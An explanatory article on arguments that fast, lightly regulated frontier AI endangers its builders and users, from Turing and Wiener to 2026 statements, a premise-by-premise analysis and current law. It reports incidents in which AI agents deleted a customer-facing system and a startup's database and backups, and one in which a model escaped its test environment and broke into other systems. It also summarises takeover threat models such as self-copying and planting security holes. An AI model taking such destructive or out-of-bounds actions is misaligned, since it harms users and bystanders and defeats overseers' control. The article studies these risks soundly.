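# Arguments that unregulated development of advanced AI could be dangerous to the people who build and use it

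## How advanced AI is built, and where the warnings began

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means general-purpose artificial intelligence at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build it, and hundreds of millions of people use it for advice, companionship and work. Many scientists, including some who lead those companies, argue that developing it fast and with few binding rules endangers many people, including those who build and use it. A person can accept this argument and still reject the claim that binding rules from outside would make them safer. Alan Turing voiced the worry on British radio in 1951, long before the technology existed, and by 1965 the main arguments in the dispute were in print.

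### From text to chatbot to agent

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Software, rather than a person, sets these numbers during training. In the first stage, called pretraining, the software feeds the network an enormous amount of text and has it predict each next word or word fragment. The software then compares the prediction with the actual text and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. Over trillions of repetitions, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue and behave, because all of these help to predict text.

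After pretraining, a network can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Developers train it to do so mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high grade. The scorer may be a person, an automatic test (such as checking whether a program runs) or a second AI model that compares the attempt with a written set of principles. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In each case people choose the task and the scoring rule, but the model may learn a way of scoring well that they did not intend.

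The finished model is then used as a chatbot, which answers a person's messages, or as an agent, which takes many steps toward a goal on its own and uses tools such as a browser or a code runner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, describes the company's move from chatbots to agents. Up to 2025, its staff asked a chatbot for short pieces of code and pasted the output into their own files. Agents then began to write and edit whole files, and by mid-2026 they ran the code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents. The change matters for safety because a chatbot's mistake usually does damage through a person who believes it, while an agent can delete a file or send a payment before anyone has checked its output.

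Developers often describe advanced AI systems as grown more than designed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), uses the phrase in *An Alien Mind* and explains that such a system is, to a first approximation, the result of repeating one simple optimisation step with a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the system, much as neuroscientists find them in a brain, but they cannot fully explain how the whole works. When a neural network misbehaves, there is no faulty line of code to find, as there would be in an ordinary program. Pachocki writes that large training runs are experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

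Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook treatment, adds that the system must keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether the system tries to do the task it has been given. Value alignment is whether it holds to general principles and acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when somebody is trying to mislead it. A system could have goal alignment without value alignment, and it would then diligently carry out a badly worded order.

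METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's post gives about four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the figure was at least sixteen hours, because few of its tasks were longer. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, though it warns that lines of code measure quantity and not quality. However, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in September 2026 had still needed a person to step in at least once. Apart from METR's, these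 figures come from companies describing their own products. All the figures describe software work, where progress has been quick and success is easy to check.

### Turing and Wiener

Writers of fiction were the first to suggest that machines might take control from people. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces the idea to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. The mathematician Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, made it a serious prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human ability, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, a prospect Butler had raised in his novel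 *Erewhon*. Turing's argument rests only on this gap in ability. He did not explain why machines that people had built for their own purposes would come to act against them.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offered an explanation in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began with an existing IBM program that played checkers (draughts). The simplest kind of game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, adds them up for each possible move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops playing from time to time, goes through the record of past games and works out which weights would have best fitted the won games. Wiener reported that after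 ten to twenty hours of this, the program could beat the man who had written it. The programmer had built the learning procedure, but he no longer had a working understanding of why the machine chose one move over another.

Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they make, but he argued that if the machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they understand it only after the damage is done. An off-switch does not solve this problem, since an operator also needs information to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

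People still quote Wiener's warning that a machine can follow an order correctly and produce a result that the person giving it did not want. A factory owner programs his plant for maximum output of bottles, and a mountain of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned strategy from war games wins on points under the rules of the game but loses the country. In both cases the machine works correctly, but the order leaves out part of what the person wanted. Wiener wrote that people who hand work to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a technical survey, quotes this passage as an early statement of the alignment problem.

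Wiener's warning was new in two ways. His machine can be fast, narrow and rather stupid, whereas Turing's has to be cleverer than people in general. And the first person harmed is the machine's owner, a bottle manufacturer who chose it, set its goal and expected to profit. This makes it an early case of danger to the person who uses the technology.

The same article also contains a weaker, less mechanical argument. Wiener observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. As evidence, he cited the Greek philosopher-slaves who must often have governed their less intelligent Roman masters. But humans start with wishes of their own, so the argument applies to machines only if training gives them something that works like a wish. The bottle factory example does not depend on that assumption.

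### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied within months in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in rare malfunctions. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by the programmer's rules, and that it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. Anyone who believes otherwise, Samuel argued, believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

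This is the first version of an objection that people still make. They now argue that a language model only recombines its training text, or only does what its training rewarded and its user typed, so talk of machines escaping control is a category mistake. Much of this objection is true, so it is worth examining in detail.

Samuel was right if "put in" means that everything a machine does is caused by what people gave it. Wiener had no need to deny that, since the bankrupt bottle-maker got exactly what he had put in. But if it means that a machine does only what people foresaw and wanted, the checkers program was already a counterexample, because it beat Samuel with moves he had not foreseen. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions shifts from the first meaning to the second, but a goal can follow strictly from a programmer's instructions and still be one he would have forbidden, had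 he thought of it.

Samuel's other claim, that the machine must first have instructions on how to proceed, was stronger in 1960 than it is now. He had chosen the list of features that his program could weigh, and Wiener conceded that the list was rigid. Nobody writes such a list for a neural network. Anthropic writes of its own engineering work in 2026 that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method". This is a company's description of its own product, but pretraining and reinforcement learning are designed to produce this result.

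Samuel continued to reject fears about AI. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) describes the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly two decades later, in comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later views an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged that events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified. The preceding twenty years had been quiet, but most computers of that period followed explicit instructions and learned nothing. Their good record is therefore little evidence against Wiener's thesis, which concerned machines that learn.

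Samuel's complaint that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings holds up well. He quoted with approval Wiener's own statement from the 1950s that the machine's dangers were merely "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener never entirely abandoned that view. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that there was definitely such a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men traced the trouble to people. Samuel took this as a reason to stop worrying about machines, but it is at least as good a reason to examine who builds them, who relies on them, and what either group could gain from carelessness.

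### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea that machines might improve themselves. Good (1962) suggested that once people had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby by spending many times as much, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought an explosive development of science would follow.

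Three years later, Good (1965) set out the idea as a short deduction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would thus be the last invention that people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it.

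By definition, a machine that beats people at everything also beats them at design. But better designs lead to an explosion only if each generation improves on the last by enough to keep the process going, and if design is what holds progress back. Anthropic, which takes the scenario seriously, has seen a small counter-example in its own work, where Claude produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck. Experiments, chips and electricity may also limit the pace of progress, however clever the designer is.

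Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, so he was not arguing for caution either. His sentence saying this comes first in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He mentioned the danger only in a subordinate clause, and in effect proposed that the machine itself should solve the problem of controlling it. The idea still has support at OpenAI, where Pachocki lists an automated AI researcher, to be used for work on alignment, among the company's priorities.

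### 2023 to 2026: the builders join in

For half a century, only a small group of people gave this warning. *TASRA* lists books and papers on superintelligent machines from 2001 onward, and a technical literature on alignment from about 2014. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought the question to a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not. This was a more specific request than Wiener's, who had asked his readers to use their imagination, but the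 pause did not happen.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The claim was old, but it drew attention because of who signed it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists whose work had made the systems possible. The statement gave no mechanism, probability or remedy, which is presumably why so many people who disagreed about all three could sign it. It is evidence of what the signatories were willing to say in public. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues set out the reasoning at greater length in *Science* in 2024.

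Unlike that statement, the builders' warnings of 2026 gave reasons from inside the companies. Anthropic's post, which Scientific American dates to 4 June, discussed Good's idea under its modern name, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. It also described a danger that Good had passed over. Today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions. If such models build their successors, the faults could compound with each generation, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. The company thought it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down or pause, and expected to do so itself if its rivals verifiably did the same.

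Anthropic sells the systems whose power it was describing, and its evidence came largely from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. The forecast about compounding faults is a conjecture, which Anthropic presented as one of several possible outcomes. Another was that models would turn out sound enough to solve the alignment problem themselves. By September, other builders were blunter. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down, as Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported.

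## What it means for AI to endanger its own builders and users

Wiener's bottle manufacturer loses his business because a machine carried out his order. In Anthropic's account of compounding faults, humanity loses control of its future. Both are dangers to people who build or use AI, but they differ in how likely and how harmful they are and in whether anyone could recover, so a claim that covers both needs a definition that distinguishes between them.

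### Chance, size and who bears the harm

Risk analysts usually measure a danger by multiplying the chance of a harm by its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage in their field to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would kill 50 people, the danger is 0.05 expected deaths. By this measure, AI endangers its builders and users to the extent that it increases the expected harm to them.

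The word "adds" means that harm is measured against what would have happened without the AI. An agent that deletes a file adds no harm if the engineer would have deleted the same file by hand. The word "themselves" excludes harm to strangers, unless it also harms the builder or user, for instance through a lawsuit.

Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity leaves out some things that people care about. The encyclopedia compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second has half as many expected deaths, but a reasonable person might still accept the first to avoid the larger disaster. The calculation also requires a probability. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody has such records for advanced AI, least of all for a catastrophe that has never happened. The result is also the same whether people chose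 the risk or had it forced on them. The encyclopedia argues that any reasonably complete ethics of risk must distinguish between risks people take voluntarily, risks others impose on them with their acceptance, and risks others impose without it.

### Who is hurt, who could know and who pays

Some failures hurt only the user. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Other failures hurt the builder, as when an agent damages the company's own computers, a thief copies a model or a court award ruins the firm, but these seldom hurt the builder alone. A thief can use a stolen model to harm other people, and a ruinous court award usually starts with an injury to somebody else. A large enough failure would hurt everyone, including the system's builders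 and bystanders who neither made it nor chose to rely on it.

| Who is harmed | Example | Who can see the harm coming | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users alone | An agent erases the work of the firm that ran it | The builder, from its tests; the user only after a warning or a bad experience | The user, unless a contract or court shifts the loss |
| The builder alone | An agent damages the builder's own systems | The builder, at least in part | The builder's owners and staff |
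| Bystanders | An agent breaks into another company's computers | The builder, if anyone | The bystander first; the builder if a court holds it liable |
| Everyone, builders included | People permanently lose control of AI | Nobody with confidence; builders have the best evidence | Everyone, with no one left outside to compensate them |

The builder has the best information about its system, but it bears all the harm from a failure only when no one else is hurt. In that case, it has both the knowledge and the motive to be careful. In all other cases, at least some of the harm falls on people who did not make the decision, which economists call an externality.

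### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a forty-day fasting plan, gets one, and injures himself by following it. The chatbot did what he asked, which in Pachocki's terms is goal alignment without value alignment. The plan still counts as a danger to the user if it made the injury more likely than what he would otherwise have found in a library or a search engine. The injury is evidence that developers cannot control their systems only if they had tried to make the chatbot refuse or warn him. If he had instead asked for help poisoning a neighbour, the victim would have been a bystander, and the user would have caused the harm.

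A failure at Amazon is harder to classify, because the company both made the tool and used it. In mid-December 2025, engineers at its cloud division, AWS, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that, according to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, the agent chose to delete and recreate the whole environment, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon instead blamed "user error", specifically badly configured access controls, and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon said no customer had enquired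 about the interruption, but neither confirmed nor denied that an agent had deleted a production environment.

Both accounts can be true. An engineer can grant too much access, and an agent can then use that access in a way that a careful colleague would not. The definition of danger covers both, because the chance of harm includes the chance that people set the tool up badly. Amazon's stronger point was that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. If manual work caused such outages just as often, the agent would have added no danger. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but neither article gives the failure rates needed to check this. Amazon afterwards required a second person to review access to production systems, so it evidently thought the arrangement needed a further check.

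In the last case, a catastrophe kills the builders only because it kills everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people build advanced AI, that 8 billion people are alive, and that the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening. Each builder then has a 1 per cent chance of dying from it, which is a serious personal danger. The expected deaths are 80 builders and about 80 million people in all. It is therefore true that AI endangers its builders, but this leaves out nearly all of the harm. Even if all the builders considered one another's deaths as well as their own, they would count only one-millionth of the expected deaths. A builder could not escape the danger by resigning, because a rival's system could also cause the catastrophe.

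### The 2024 statement in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the best-known statement of the general argument, is mainly about this last sort of harm. Twenty-five researchers, including Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, published it in *Science* in May 2024. The paper starts from two weaknesses of training. The score that developers use usually leaves out part of what they want, as the order did in Wiener's bottle factory. The training data also never cover every situation, so a system that behaves well in training may pursue something else in a new setting.

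According to the researchers, a highly capable agent with a wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as a computer worm does, or plant security holes in the code it writes. It might not need to do any of this. Companies, governments and armies may hand decisions over to AI systems once these work faster and more cheaply than people, and may cut back on human checks for fear of losing to competitors. The researchers argue that either route could end in an irreversible loss of control, and at worst in human extinction.

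As remedies, they ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Developers of the most powerful systems would have the burden of proving that risks stay within acceptable limits, by presenting a structured, evidence-based argument called a "safety case". Governments would give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development, hold companies liable for foreseeable harm, and prepare to license or halt the most dangerous work. Until such rules exist, companies would publish "if-then" commitments that name the safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

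The point about training scores is well established. It is much less certain that a badly specified goal would lead to an irreversible loss of control, and the researchers report a lack of consensus about exactly how such risks arise. They argue for regulation mostly by comparison with medicines, finance and nuclear power, and they do not estimate the burden their measures would impose. They do try to limit it by exempting small, predictable models from heavy procedures and by letting requirements relax if progress slows.

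The University of Oxford announced the paper in *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), which compared the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million annual budget with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison shows how little the United States was then spending on AI oversight, but not how much more spending would have helped.

The *Science* paper treats builders and users mainly as members of the public. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may reap the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences", which places most of the harm outside the company. Showing that builders and users face dangers specific to them requires further evidence, such as the outage at Amazon.

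In 2024 the researchers wrote that AI systems had limited autonomy, and that some of the failures they feared had appeared only in theory or in laboratory experiments. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, among others. On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, responded with an open letter. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reported that they want an international body to standardise how developers contain AI systems, record every containment failure and eventually make each one public. The break-in is direct evidence that an advanced system can act outside the limits its developers set and harm a bystander. It is weaker evidence about irreversible loss of control, because people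 could recover from the intrusion.

Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) warn in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months, with little or no human oversight. The writers include Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song, who had all signed the 2024 paper, but also senior people at AI companies, among them Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They go further than the *Science* paper by asking for auditors stationed inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI abilities grow. Their evidence includes Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

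Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the writers say a shortage of computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could stop one. It also reports that the company scientists signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures are evidence of what well-placed individuals fear and do not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to the proposals.

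### The argument in five premises

The general argument combines claims about engineering, competition and government, and a reader may accept some of them without the rest. It has five premises:

1. Developers cannot reliably make advanced AI systems act as intended, or verify that they do.
2. The resulting failures already harm users.
3. The caution of builders and users does not hold the risk at a level they would accept if they could decide jointly.
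4. As AI systems become more able, a failure could be vast and irreversible.
5. Binding rules from outside would lower the risk by more than they cost.

The claim that AI is dangerous to its builders and users requires only some of the first four premises. Premise 2 is enough to conclude that AI endangers users today, even if it never causes a catastrophe. Premises 1 and 4 together are enough to conclude that AI endangers everyone, even if no user has yet been harmed, because a system that nobody can verify and that could do enormous damage carries some chance of doing it. Someone can therefore think AI is dangerous while dismissing talk of extinction or while finding the present harms trivial.

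Premise 3 is that the danger is larger than the people involved would choose. Suppose each of several companies would like all of them to spend six more months on testing, but each releases its model now because it expects the others to do so. All of them then run a larger risk than any of them wanted. Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same fits this pattern, although a company risks little by making such a statement. If premise 3 is false, AI might be dangerous in the way driving is, where people know roughly what they risk and judge the benefits worth it.

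The case for regulation also needs premise 5. A person can accept the first four premises and still reject this one because they expect regulators to write bad rules, or expect rules in one country to hand the lead to a less careful one. Neither reason makes AI any safer. An alarming incident raises the possible benefit of a rule that works, but it does not show that any particular rule would work. Premise 5 may also hold for one rule and fail for another. A duty to report break-ins is far less burdensome than a power to halt training, so it takes less evidence to justify.

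### May adults accept the risk for themselves?

Test pilots and mountaineers take risks that most people would refuse, and free societies generally let them. If an adult may risk his life to climb a mountain, it seems odd to forbid him to risk his files, or even his health, to use a helpful machine. People who make this objection can accept that AI is dangerous and that rules would reduce the danger, and still hold that the choice belongs to the person who takes the risk.

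In *On Liberty*, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the principle that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, he wrote, "is not a sufficient warrant". People seem to make a similar distinction in practice. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with the yearly benefit people gained from various activities. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, he found that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. But what people tolerate may differ from what they would choose with good information. Starr himself cautioned in *Social benefit versus technological risk* that authorities or dogma can influence the public's acceptance of risk.

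Mill set out conditions on the principle in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*. If someone starts across a bridge that inspectors have found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the person crossing does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child or in no state to reflect. Mill also allowed the state to require a warning label on poison, since no buyer can wish to remain ignorant of what he has bought.

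A label helps only if somebody knows which risks to list on it. A mountaineer can inspect a rope and look up how many people have died on a route, but the user of an AI agent usually cannot inspect the model, and its developer may not know how it will behave either. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model may show it in a slightly different setting. A developer can still warn users of the general risks, and many users already know them. In a survey of 1,100 software developers that TechTarget cites, 96 per cent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code, but the figures still suggest that many professionals knowingly take the risk, and on this point they support the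 objection.

Knowing about a risk does little for people who cannot refuse it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS outages blamed on AI tools* cites unnamed sources who said Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools at least once a week. An engineer there can resign, as a test pilot can, but he has less freedom than a hobbyist who can close the program. A small firm may likewise adopt agents because its competitors have cut their costs with them. Mill did not think that protecting workers in dangerous trades invaded their liberty, and he thought it undeniable in principle that the state may control employers for that purpose. He also called trade a social act, which brings sellers' conduct under society's jurisdiction. He still generally opposed restrictions on producers, because he thought they failed to achieve their aims. By his reasoning, the case for rules that bind AI companies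 therefore depends on premise 5.

The objection is weakest when the harm reaches other people. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. Some rental firms then could not find the records of customers who had arrived to collect their cars. Neither those firms nor their customers had chosen to use the agent.

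Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes how several weaknesses combined to cause the loss. The agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume. The cloud provider, Railway, let a single command erase the volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. The startup, PocketOS, still had a three-month-old backup, and its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours with customers rebuilding later bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had wrongly guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. A model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the evidence that the safeguards failed does not depend on that account.

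An activity is not wrong merely because it puts other people at risk. If everyone could veto any risk that others impose, a single resident could forbid all driving in her town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a less drastic rule, under which each person has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of exchange that works to her advantage. Driving fits this rule because drivers endanger one another but each gains from being able to drive. Whether AI fits it depends on how widely the benefits spread and whether they reach the people exposed to AI's failures. A bystander might get better medicine from the same industry whose agent broke into her employer's computers. She would have much less reason to accept the exchange if the benefits went mainly to shareholders.

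The objection faces a further difficulty if the loss of control is permanent. Mill held that no one may sell himself into slavery, because respect for a person's choices cannot extend to a choice that ends all his later ones. If advanced AI could permanently remove people's power to direct their own future, a user's consent could not justify that outcome even for himself, and certainly not for people who never consented. This reply is only as strong as premise 4, and it does not apply to recoverable harms, such as a coding assistant losing a week's work.

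The objection still holds where the losses fall only on informed adults who could have declined. A programmer who has read the warnings may run an unreliable agent on his own files, and investors may put their savings into an AI company that could fail. Liberty also counts against rules that keep a product from its buyers, as distinct from rules about how companies test it. Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase of poison, because this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to obtain for legitimate uses. Requiring every adult to get a licence before using a chatbot would be open to the same complaint.

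## How much regulation there is at the end of 2026

Every AI company has to obey some laws, and one that deceives its investors or leaks its customers' records can end up in court like any other firm. "Unregulated" is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on what a government requires of companies specifically because they build advanced AI, and on the stage of the work at which those requirements apply.

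### Degrees of regulation

Governments have roughly six options, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Degree | What it means for the developer | An example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General law only | Obey the laws that bind every business | The starting point everywhere |
| Voluntary promises | Make commitments that no court will enforce | The White House accord of September 2026 |
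| Compulsory disclosure | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | California's SB 53 |
| Compulsory outside audits | Let independent experts check the work | The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress |
| Approval before release | Wait for official permission to launch | China's rules for public chatbots |
| Prohibition | Do not build or release the system at all | The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, another US bill |

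The order reflects how much freedom a developer loses on paper. In practice, a disclosure law with a heavy fine may constrain a company more than an audit law with none, and a government can combine several of these measures. A law's effect also depends on which companies it covers. Most of the laws use a threshold of training computation, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's 10^26, so the European rules cover smaller models.

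### Europe, Britain and China

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test their models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

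The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring companies to act on the risks they find, but they do not need permission to release a model.

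The United Kingdom relies on general law and cooperation. Parliament has passed no statute on advanced AI, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models before release because the companies agree to it. The institute's American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to an Associated Press report carried in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

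China regulates the launch of chatbots more tightly than either. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, which in practice means it needs approval before release. Much of the scrutiny concerns what a chatbot tells the public, including on politics, so a model could pass and still be hard to control. The Measures exempt developers who do not offer their system to the public in mainland China.

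### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

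New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Penalties under the state laws range from $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

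These fines are small for the companies concerned. California counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005 per cent, whereas the European maximum would be $600 million, or 3 per cent. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a public lawsuit may hurt a company more than the fine does.

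The duty to report also depends on how the law defines an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also count cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. California's provision on loss of control refers to death and bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lawyer could argue that a similar event need not be reported unless it involved deception.

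California added two laws in September 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would require companies to use such auditors during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. The legislature would still have to turn these recommendations into law.

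### Federal testing and the White House accord

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of advanced AI. Its testing arrangements are based on an executive order of 2 June 2026, summarised in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check what the companies had agreed to.

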